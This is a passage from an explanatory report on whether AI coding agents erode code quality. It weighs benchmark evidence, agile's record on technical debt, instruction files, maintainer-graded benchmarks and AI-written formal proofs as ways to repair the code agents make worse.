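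| Feedback on errors | None from the hidden tests | Tests that the agent chooses to run | A list of requirements based on failing tests |
| Same task on clean code | No | Yes | No |

### Does this predict decline in real products?

In SlopCodeBench, agents get no user complaints, code reviews or test failure reports, so they repair only the errors they happen to notice. A maintained product gets all three kinds of feedback, which determine whether errors grow or shrink in the model above. SWE-CI supports this, since agents given a list of what still failed kept moving closer to the target even though they broke things along the way.

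We also can't learn much from the benchmarks about programs that are years old. Their longest runs have 23 steps, and people wrote most of the code in the SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI projects and had already chosen its structure. An agent that starts from a sound design may do less harm than one that has to create its own, or it may gradually make the design worse. Larsen and Moghaddam's study of Java projects gives some support to the first possibility, since the number of architectural problems hardly changed in the six months after the projects adopted agents.

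On the other hand, benchmarks may make agents look better than they are, because tests check only what a program does. METR (2026) paid maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of repair tasks. It concluded that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers who reject such patches are protecting the project's structure, which these benchmarks' pass rates don't measure.

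Real teams also can't assume that repairs will keep up with errors. The teams in the Faros data produced more bugs as they used more AI, and merged more changes without review. A team like that has raised *v* without raising *r* enough to match, and is closer to the unattended benchmark than its managers might think. The company that asked its engineers for twice as many pull requests apparently kept up with repairs, at least for the errors that people noticed.

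The benchmarks are therefore best read as a forecast for teams that let agents work without review or good tests, as Zechner describes. For those teams, there is strong evidence that working features break and stay broken, although today's models would probably score better than the published results on SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI. The evidence that each error makes the next one more likely is much weaker. A team can check this in its own records by comparing how often changes fail in files with many open bugs and in similar files with few, though it would need to account for difficult files attracting both bugs and failed changes.

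## Did agile practice already encourage shipping unfinished work?

Unattended agents break features and leave a mess for later, but human teams did the same long before agents arrived. One popular explanation is that agile development, a family of methods for building software in short cycles, encourages this. If that is right, AI has sped up a habit that companies already had, and better models alone won't fix it. Agile methods are widespread. In an early 2025 survey by the research firm Forrester, 95% of respondents called agile practices critical to their organisation, according to ITPro's *Agile development might be 25 years old*.

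### What agile replaced

Agile's founders reacted against "heavyweight" processes, especially waterfall development, in which a team completes each phase, such as planning, before starting the next. One executive told ITPro that a team could plan for six months and then build for three years, cut off from its users. Another remembered projects in which teams spent half their time on specifications and hoped the parts would fit together months later.

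In February 2001, 17 people met at the Snowbird ski resort in Utah and wrote the Manifesto for Agile Software Development. According to Simple Thread's *Agile at 20*, they were practitioners rather than managers, and many already had their own methods. The inventors of Scrum and Extreme Programming, for example, were promoting those methods by the mid-1990s.

The Manifesto sets out four preferences: people over processes and tools, working software over thorough documentation, collaboration with customers over contract negotiation, and responding to change over following a plan. Twelve principles accompany them, which Simple Thread's *The 12 Principles of Agile* reproduces. Four of them matter most here:

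- Teams should deliver working software every couple of weeks to every couple of months, and preferably sooner.
- "Working software is the primary measure of progress."
- Sponsors, developers and users should be able to keep up a constant pace indefinitely.
- "Continuous attention to technical excellence and good design enhances agility."

As written, the agile principles rule out trading structure for speed, because a team can't keep up a constant pace if each change makes the next one harder. In practice, a manager can see whether the software works today but usually has to take the developers' word that the design is good.

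### One feature, delivered two ways

Suppose the online shop wants to sell coffee by monthly subscription. In the first scenario, the team spends a week building a feature that lets customers subscribe to one coffee at one price, and cancel. The developer tests that a subscription started on January 31 renews properly in February and that cancelling stops the next charge. Subscriptions use the same payment code as the checkout. The team releases this, then adds a choice of coffees in the second week, a pause button in the third and discount codes in the fourth. If the owner loses interest after two weeks, the shop still has a modest feature that works.

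In the second version, the developer starts on everything at once. After three weeks, the owner sees an impressive demo with a sign-up page, a menu of coffees and a pause button. But the pause button doesn't stop the charges yet, the payment code is a hurried copy of the checkout code, and nobody has written any tests. If work stops here, the shop has nothing it can safely release.

Small pieces are also easier to debug. If each change has a 5% chance of breaking something, independently of the others, a release containing one change fails 5% of the time and a release containing ten fails about 40% of the time. The number of faulty changes is the same either way. But after a one-change release fails, the developer knows where to look, whereas a failed ten-change release has ten suspects and 45 pairs that might be clashing. (This also means that a team's failure rate can go up just because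 it puts more into each release.)

Small releases can still be unfinished, though. The team could release something every week and copy the payment code every time, and the owner would be happy for months. In *Technical debt and agile software development practices and processes*, Holvitie, Licorish and colleagues (2018) explain that owners miss this because only the developers know when a hastily built part needs redesigning before the next piece of work can rely on it.

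### The case against agile

Critics say that agile, as companies practise it, rewards small, visible and structurally unfinished work. In Scrum, the most widely used agile method, a team picks items from a "backlog" of wanted work and works on them in "sprints", fixed periods that often last two weeks. Many teams give each item points for difficulty and call the total they finish in a sprint their velocity. Managers who turn velocity into a target give the team a reason to skip refactoring, because it rarely earns points.

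A minimum viable product, the smallest version of a product that a company can release to learn whether customers want it, creates a similar temptation. Releasing one can be a sound use of technical debt in Cunningham's original sense. But if the product sells, customers ask for more features, and the rewrite that would remove the debt has to compete with those requests for developers' time.

The wording of the principles has drifted too. The University of Oxford's *Agile Principles* gives the principle about working software the heading "Measure done by released features". A team could release many features that way while ignoring technical excellence, which is a separate principle further down the list.

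Some of the harshest criticism of agile practice comes from its own founders and advocates. In *Flaccid Scrum* (2009), Fowler, who signed the Manifesto, described a typical failure in which a company adopts Scrum's meetings and sprints, but after a while progress is slow "because the code base is a mess". Scrum focuses on project management and deliberately leaves out technical practices, which Fowler thought made the problem worse for many teams.

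Shore explains in *The Decline and Fall of Agile* that teams drop up-front design because it doesn't work in short cycles, but Scrum doesn't include a replacement. Two or three years later, they call a consultant like Shore to complain that changes take too long and cost too much. The Agile Alliance's *Iterating Toward Legacy* calls this Scrum's "Achilles heel", at least on long projects that do Scrum poorly.

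Other founders complain about the people who took over agile. Robert C. Martin, another signatory, told the software company 8th Light (2018) that project managers had crowded into the movement until "they pushed the programmers out". In *Agile is Dead (Long Live Agility)* (2014), the signatory Dave Thomas argued that consultants and vendors had made the word meaningless. In his own short version of the method, a team finds out where it is, takes a small step towards its goal, learns from it and repeats. When two options are about equally valuable, the team should "take the path that makes future change easier", a rule that would stop it from shipping the copied payment code.

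### The case for agile

Agile's defenders reply that agile has always had this discipline in Extreme Programming. The method's creator, Kent Beck, popularised its best-known practice, test-driven development. The developer writes a small test for something the program can't do yet and checks that it fails. They then write just enough code to pass the test, use the test to catch mistakes as they tidy the code's structure, and start again. This tidying, called refactoring, is therefore part of the work on every feature, and nobody has to ask a manager for time to do it. Developers also work in pairs, so somebody reviews the code as it is written.

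Scrum has its own safeguard, the Definition of Done, a written standard that every item must meet before it counts as complete. Under Scrum's rules, a team can't release an item that falls short, or even show it at the end of the sprint. The shop's half-built subscriptions would have gone back on the backlog. But the organisation or team writes the standard, and may leave out tests and refactoring.

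Fowler defends Scrum on similar grounds. Prominent Scrum advocates always told him that good technical practices were essential, even though the method doesn't specify them. There may also be many failing Scrum projects simply because Scrum is widely used. Ron Jeffries, another signatory, reports that Scrum's co-inventor, Jeff Sutherland, had never seen a Scrum team become "hyper-productive" without Extreme Programming's practices. Jeffries also says he was paid to teach Scrum teams how to finish things.

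The strongest statistical evidence for the defence comes from the early DORA surveys, which *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) brought together. The teams that released most often had the fewest failures, the opposite of what we would expect if speed came at the expense of quality. In a talk that IT Revolution, the book's publisher, put online, the speaker says that throughput and stability "all move together" across four years and more than 23,000 data points. By 2019, DORA had found this for six years in a row and, as quoted by Code Climate, a vendor of engineering tools, concluded that speed and stability "enable each other".

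This does refute the idea that fast teams are generally careless, but it doesn't show that a given team can speed up without losing stability. A skilled team might release 40 times a month with 2% failures while a struggling one releases four times with 10%. The faster team is also more stable, yet either team could raise its failure rate by skipping tests to release more often. The surveys also measured delivery rather than code quality, so a team could have scored well for a year or two while the structure of its code decayed. They didn't compare agile teams with waterfall teams either. They support habits such as automated testing and small, frequent releases, which Extreme Programming recommends and many Scrum teams leave out.

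### What the studies of technical debt could measure

Researchers have not really established whether agile projects build up more technical debt than others. In 2017, Behutiye and colleagues published a systematic review of debt in agile projects. It covered 38 articles, according to Holvitie and colleagues, and sorted the causes, consequences and ways of managing debt that other researchers had described. A review like this shows what people believe causes debt, but it can't show how much debt agile causes unless the underlying studies compared similar projects that did and didn't use agile.

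Holvitie and colleagues asked 184 practitioners in Brazil, Finland and New Zealand how agile practices affect technical debt. Respondents thought the practices reduce it, especially coding standards and refactoring. They said most of the debt is in old software that companies still rely on. These are opinions about practices the respondents may have chosen themselves, and nobody inspected their code. Still, Scrum doesn't require the practices they rated highest.

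*Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) is a larger survey, of 653 practitioners in six countries. They most often cited deadlines as the cause of technical debt, and late delivery, low maintainability and rework as its effects. Shortcuts that people take to meet one deadline therefore seem to make them miss later ones. The survey covers the software industry in general, so it can't separate the deadlines that sprints create from those that come from customers or a sales team.

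Smaller studies suggest that much of the pressure comes from outside the development team. Klinger and colleagues interviewed four software architects and found that people in non-technical roles often drove the decision to take on debt. Codabux and Williams studied 28 practitioners at a company adopting agile, and they blamed debt on managers' decisions and a lack of time and staff.

### What AI changes

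AI makes it tempting to work in larger pieces, because the faster the coding, the larger the share of time a team seems to save by combining its work. Suppose each of the four subscription features takes two days to write and half a day to review and release. They take ten days if done separately, and eight and a half if done as one large change with a single half-day review, a saving of 15%. If an agent cuts the writing to half a day per feature, the separate pieces take four days and the large change takes two and a half, a saving of almost 38%. But these savings depend on reviewing four features as quickly as one, which is only possible by reading less carefully. The larger pull requests and longer reviews in the Faros data look like the result of teams trying this.

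Fowler worried in *Fragments: February 18* that AI could bring back waterfall by encouraging people to write a long specification and wait for a finished program. A waterfall project that takes an afternoon does much less harm than one that takes three years, because users can reject the result the same day. But a developer still has to check all the unfamiliar code produced that afternoon. Fowler thinks AI hasn't changed the value of releasing small slices and should make the cycle faster.

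DORA tested part of this in its 2025 survey. It scored teams on how small their batches were, using the number of lines in their latest change, the number of changes in a typical release, and how long a task takes. DORA found a moderate link between AI adoption and better products where batches were very small, and no clear link where they were very large. When batches were small, AI adoption was also associated with less friction in people's work, but its link to people's sense of their own effectiveness was slightly weaker. DORA attributes this weaker link to developers feeling effective when AI quickly produces a lot of code, and considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

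Google Cloud goes further and tells customers that small batches make speed lead to better products "rather than instability". That may well be true, since small changes are much easier to review and undo, but DORA's survey supports it only indirectly. Delivery instability isn't among the seven outcomes that DORA lists its recommended practices as improving for teams using AI.

In *Augmented Coding & Design*, Beck, one of agile's founders, compares good development to breathing, with adding a feature as the inhale and improving the structure as the exhale. Beck says agents only inhale, adding another 20 lines to a function that was already too long, until even the agent spends hours failing to add the next feature. Beck has restarted projects several times for this reason. This is one expert's experience, but it fits the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured.

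Beck has found it helpful to tell the agent only what it needs for the next step, so that it can't run ahead. This amounts to working in small batches. But Beck doesn't think anybody has a full solution. In *Genie Tarpit*, Beck also points out that most teams were already "muddling" before AI, with software that mostly worked and was hard to change. Beck thinks agents left alone do worse than those teams, both in what the code does now and in how easily it can change.

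AI could also help the disciplined version of agile by making tests easier to write. Companies often avoided Extreme Programming because its technical practices, with pair programming added, looked as though they would slow development by 50%. A TechBeacon article describes a talk whose speaker estimated that fewer than 1% of organisations really practised it, while at least half used Scrum. An agent that writes the tests removes part of the objection about speed. At the 2026 retreat that Fowler reported on, participants described test-driven development as the strongest form of prompt engineering. Fowler keeps hearing the same from heavy users of AI, but admits he worries about confirmation bias.

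The benefit depends on writing the test first. If an agent writes the refund code first, it may then write a test that expects the refund page to subtract only one discount code, because that is what the code does. That test would pass now and fail if someone fixed the defect. A test written first has to be based on what the shop wants, and someone still has to decide what the right refund is. Love (2026), a developer who tried to make agents work this way, found that they often ignored the instruction or wrote some tests without working in small steps or tidying the code. Love was using models from the end of 2025, and newer ones may be better at it.

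### Where the fault lies

The pressure to ship unfinished work is older than agile. In 1992 Cunningham warned about leaving technical debt unaddressed, and in 1994 Parnas warned about rushed developers, both before the Agile Manifesto. In an essay on essential technical practices, Jeffries considers whether agile teams skip them because of a lack of skill or schedule pressure, and usually blames a lack of "will" rather than skill. The speaker in the TechBeacon article spent years talking to companies about quality without success, then began talking about speed, and they "were all ears".

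Agile itself shares the blame if most companies adopt its meetings and drop its engineering practices. Its advocates tend to explain every failed project by saying the team wasn't really doing agile, a defense that no evidence could ever refute. Scrum removed the long design phase, required a visible result every few weeks, and left teams to look elsewhere for the practices that keep code healthy. Martin Reynolds, an executive at the software company Harness, told ITPro that under constant pressure for features, technical debt easily sinks to the bottom of the backlog, where it gets worse over time.

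Commercial pressure therefore looks like the main cause of shipping unfinished work. Scrum seems to make that pressure easier to give in to, while the Manifesto's principles mostly discourage the practice. This judgement rests on history and testimony, since nobody has measured technical debt in matched agile and non-agile projects.

Companies are already repeating the pattern with AI. In *Cycles of disruption in the tech industry* (2026), Orosz talks with Beck and Fowler about companies that track how often developers open pull requests. This metric works much like velocity and is even easier to inflate with an agent. Beck expects AI to run into the same problem agile did: people inside a company often have incentives that don't match its goal of better software. Fowler sees a "snake-oil" industry forming around AI, as one did around agile.

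Before AI agents, managers who refused to make time for tests and refactoring could say that they took up too much of the developers' week. The one real difference now is that agents can do much of the typing for both. The remaining work is mostly checking the result, which requires someone who understands the program well, and reviewers were already short of time.

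## Can AI repair the code it makes worse?

Some engineers accept that AI makes code messier but argue that messy code is less of a problem than it used to be. Agents can now do much of the reading and careful editing that make tangled code slow to change, and future models will probably do it better. If this view is right, the fourth step of the argument against AI coding is much weaker.

### The cheap-repair argument

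The online shop ended up with five copies of its price calculation. Merging them by hand might take a developer three days, so nobody does it. The developer can instead ask an agent where the copies are and how they differ. The agent writes tests that record what each copy returns today, moves the logic into one function and reruns the tests. If the new function is badly designed, the agent can discard it and try another. Supervising this work may take the developer only an hour or two.

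The agent may also find that the wholesale copy rounds half a cent up and the gift-card copy rounds it down. One of them could be wrong, or an accountant could have asked for the difference years ago. Somebody has to find out which, and that takes about as long as it did before AI.

Working engineers do report repairs like this. Willison has agents do tedious cleanups in the background. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) profiles Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Devin takes on jobs that engineers never quite get to, such as codebase migrations, which move a whole program to a new language or version. Alberti considers Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model worth trusting to run overnight. (Alberti sells an agent and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral witness.)

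Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate a codebase into a mathematical form that a computer can check. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Some of the bugs were race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order and are very hard to catch by reading the code.

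AI can find flaws in old human-written code too. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. Claude therefore found serious flaws about five times as fast as Mozilla had been fixing them.

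Duffield and Graham also expect better models to make today's mess easier to fix, so a team that waits would spend less on cleanup. This has some logic, since models have improved quickly, but a better model doesn't guarantee more repairs. Later models have gained little on SlopCodeBench, and developers who lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days merged about as much as before.

AI repair can work only if agents' changes are good enough to keep, people have time to check them, the worsened code doesn't do too much damage in the meantime, and teams choose to do the repairs. GitClear's data suggest that teams mostly haven't made that choice so far, because the share of changes that move or update old code fell steeply as AI spread.

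### What a few pages of instructions do

Preventing bad code would take even less effort than repairing it. Projects can save instruction files for their AI tools with rules such as "never use magic numbers" (unexplained numbers written directly into the program). Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined whether code quality declines less in projects with such files when they adopt agents.

The researchers built a classifier that sorts projects into four levels. Level 1 projects have no saved files for AI tools, and level 2 projects have rules, settings or coding standards. Level 3 adds reusable commands or agents with particular roles, and level 4 adds workflows that coordinate several agents. Three people labelled files from 35 projects by hand, and the classifier agreed with them on the level of 34 projects.

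The researchers then used the same difference-in-differences method as Agarwal and colleagues' study of agent adoption to estimate the effect of agents on that study's open-source projects, separating projects with saved files from those without. Their main comparison covers projects that had no earlier AI code editor, 214 without saved files and 182 with them.

| Change after adopting agents | No saved instructions | Saved instructions |
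|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with instruction files, although those projects added more lines. Duplication rose about equally in projects with and without the files. That makes sense if the files mostly contain style rules, because an agent can follow a rule about magic numbers without knowing that the shop's code already calculates prices.

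The timing is the best reason to doubt that the instructions caused the difference. Only seven of the 182 projects with instructions (3.8%) had saved any before the month they adopted agents. The rest wrote theirs in that month or later, and the researchers assigned every project's level based on how it looked in November 2025, at the end of the data. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suspect that some teams wrote instructions because their code was already deteriorating, which would make the instructions look less useful than they are. But teams whose projects were going well may have had more time to write instructions, which would make the instructions look more useful than they are.

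The two groups also differed from the start. Projects with instructions had a median of 174 GitHub stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for the rest. Teams that write instructions may also review more strictly, test more or pay for better models. Projects without instructions already had unusually many warnings before they adopted agents, so the comparison of warnings is less reliable than the comparison of complexity.

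Chance could also explain the gap, because each estimate has a wide margin of error. If the two complexity estimates were independent, a difference this large would appear slightly less than one time in five even if instructions had no effect. The true odds are probably somewhat lower because the groups share comparison projects. Chance is an even more plausible explanation for the gap in warnings.

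SlopCodeBench's prompt experiment is better evidence that instructions have some effect, because the researchers chose which agents got them. Agents told to write clean code produced tidier code at first, but it mostly got worse at the usual pace. Together, the studies suggest that a team should write down its rules, because doing so takes almost no effort, but should still expect complexity to rise, since it rose 27% even in projects with instructions.

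### Would a maintainer keep the change?

Whether agents can repair code also depends on how often their changes are good enough to merge, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) benchmark tries to measure. More than 20 developers of well-known open-source projects wrote its tasks, each based on a project they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the grading, which the new version largely keeps. For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks as blockers those whose failure would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including readability and style. Ordinary tests check whether the program works, and a language model judges the quality of the code. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old,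 broken code, because a test that passes both before and after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked.

One task from the first version asked for a single function that prints every warning in a C++ program. Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was identical, but if somebody later sends warnings to a file instead of the screen, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer counted this as a blocker. Tests of the program's behaviour would have missed this small case of coupling.

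The second version has larger tasks, with model solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Agents must also be more thorough to meet its criteria. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place has to look for the same bug in similar code nearby, which the shop's developer failed to do with the refund page.

| Model, at its best setting | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost on the harder version |
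|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's merge rate by Cognition's criteria is at least that high, and it could be higher because a mergeable solution can still lose points for style. If the solutions that cleared every blocker averaged 85% on the full list of criteria, about 58% of Fable 5.2's attempts would have cleared every blocker.

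Nobody knows how people would score. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition says its audits frequently found subtle mistakes in that code. So some human code that maintainers accepted might fail the benchmark. Cognition, which chose the benchmark's standard, also sells a coding agent.

FrontierCode penalises agents for touching unrelated files or refactoring without need. Maintainers have good reason to want this, because a pull request that mixes a bug fix with a cleanup is hard to review. As a result, the benchmark mostly tests whether agents can avoid adding messy code, and is much weaker evidence of whether they can clean it up.

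Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, so models can't have seen the solutions online. In one task, the agent has to repair a billing service that leaves tax off every invoice. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate based on the buyer's address, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the rejection and still send the invoice.

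Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. Each model tried the same ten tasks eight times, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is four attempts out of 80, and replacing one or two tasks could easily change the order. Real-SWE checks whether the software behaves correctly, so a maintainer might still dislike code that passes.

For a team with a backlog, scores like these affect how much time people spend on review. Suppose agents write the changes for 200 tedious repairs, and a person needs half an hour to review each attempt. If reviewers keep half of the attempts and agents redo the others from scratch, the team needs 400 reviews, or 200 hours. If they keep 90%, it needs 222 reviews, or 111 hours. The agents' own work adds little to the total in either case. Teams can save time by sending a change back with comments instead of discarding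 it, though they still have to review the second attempt.

### What a proof adds

People might need to review less if a computer could prove that a change is correct. This is called formal verification. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or never do, and somebody constructs a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A fairly small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

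The difficulty in proving code correct used to be the labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Language models suit this work because their mistakes do no harm; as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that if AI can prove its code correct, "I'll take AI-generated code over handcrafted code".

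Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in work with the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs "fuzz tests", which feed a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, however long it runs.

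*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, describes a system that turned each existing fuzz test into a formal specification. Claude's proofs had to show that the compiled program would not fail on any input up to 64 MB. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overwrite memory.

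*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4 needed. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No one will ever read these proofs or need to.

People do have to read the specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That is valuable for security, but it's a modest requirement. The shop's refund page would satisfy it, because the page exits normally after refunding too much money.

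A stronger specification would state the right refund, but somebody would have to write it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind, which verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The project's agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the proof rests on. Humans guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications.

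Proofs also cover only what they describe. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer recounts fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, and finding a memory error in the supporting software that runs programs written in the proof language Lean, which the proof had not covered. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification for similar work but finds that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

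Even a perfect proof of a perfect specification doesn't show whether a program's architecture is good, because a specification describes what the program does, not how its parts depend on each other. Claude could prove that all five of the shop's price calculations are correct, but the next change in the tax rules would still mean finding and changing all five. The proofs would help catch a forgotten copy, because its old proof would no longer hold for the new rules.

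Proof is more useful for checking repairs. If an agent merges the five copies and proves that the new function gives the same results as the old ones, the reviewer can concentrate on the design instead of the behaviour. That would save a good deal of time, but only for teams that use proof tools. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, doubts that they will, arguing that even AI that could write every proof would make no difference unless ordinary engineers knew such proofs were possible and could reason about them.

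### Repair now, later, or start again

A team can clean up with every change, clean up later, or have an agent rewrite the program from scratch. The hours below are invented and include only people's time. A feature takes ten hours in a tidy program, and tidying up takes two more. If nobody tidies, each feature makes the next one half an hour slower. A later cleanup takes three hours per feature, because by then everyone has forgotten the details. A rewrite takes six hours per feature, because somebody has to work out what each old feature was supposed to do and check that the new version does it.

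| Features built | Tidy every time | Clean up at the end | Clean up at the end for free | Rewrite at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 hours | 70 | 55 | 85 |
| 10 | 120 | 153 | 123 | 183 |
| 20 | 240 | 355 | 295 | 415 |

The "free" column shows the best case for betting on better models, in which a future AI cleans up everything with no human effort. With five features, waiting for that AI takes less time than tidying every time. The two strategies break even at nine features. Beyond that, tidying every time takes less time, because a later cleanup can't recover the hours people have already lost to the mess.

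Fast coding leaves less time for better models to arrive and clean up the code. A team that builds one feature a month reaches the break-even point of nine features in nine months, and by then there may be several better models. If agents help the team build two a week, it reaches that point in less than five weeks. Better agents also make it easier to tidy up now. If tidying takes one hour instead of two, the break-even point falls from nine features to five.

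These results depend mostly on how quickly messy code slows people down, which nobody has measured well. If each untidied feature adds six minutes to the next one instead of half an hour, waiting for a free cleanup is the better choice until the 41st feature. The older evidence on messy code shows a gradual, noisy slowdown, which doesn't rule that out.

Rewriting looks bad in the table because a finished program contains many decisions that nobody wrote down. It makes sense for a prototype, for a program whose customers no longer use half of it, or where good tests already cover what the program must do. A team can also rewrite one part at a time. An agent can replace the shop's pricing module quite safely if the rest of the program uses it only through a fixed interface. The tangled version of the shop has no such part. Easy replacement therefore depends on good architecture, and a team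 that neglects the architecture because code is easy to replace may make it hard to replace.

### Repair capacity against code output

The main indicator for forecasters is whether a team's repair capacity, the number of flaws it can fix and check in a month, grows as fast as its code. Developers in the Faros data produced about 50% more bugs as they used more AI, so their teams need to fix that many more bugs just to keep the backlog from growing faster than before.

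Better models raise this capacity by wasting less of the reviewers' time. If reviewers went from keeping 49% of agents' changes to keeping 90%, the same people could approve about 1.8 times as many repairs. That would still not be enough for a team whose output of flawed changes had doubled. AI reviewers and proofs could raise the capacity further, at least for properties that somebody has specified.

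Counts of open flaws are currently hard to interpret because AI also makes flaws much easier to find. A project's maintainers might learn about 200 old vulnerabilities in a month without the code getting any worse. The date each flaw entered the code is therefore more informative than the date somebody reported it. Anthropic (2026) explains on a public dashboard of its search for vulnerabilities that outside security firms help check what Claude finds before anyone notifies the maintainers, who then get time to issue a fix. The gap between confirmed and fixed flaws on such a dashboard is a fairly direct measure of whether people can keep up with the discoveries.

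GitClear's figures on old code offer another test. If agents make technical debt easy to fix, teams should fix more of it, and the share of changes that update code more than a year old should stop falling and begin to rise.
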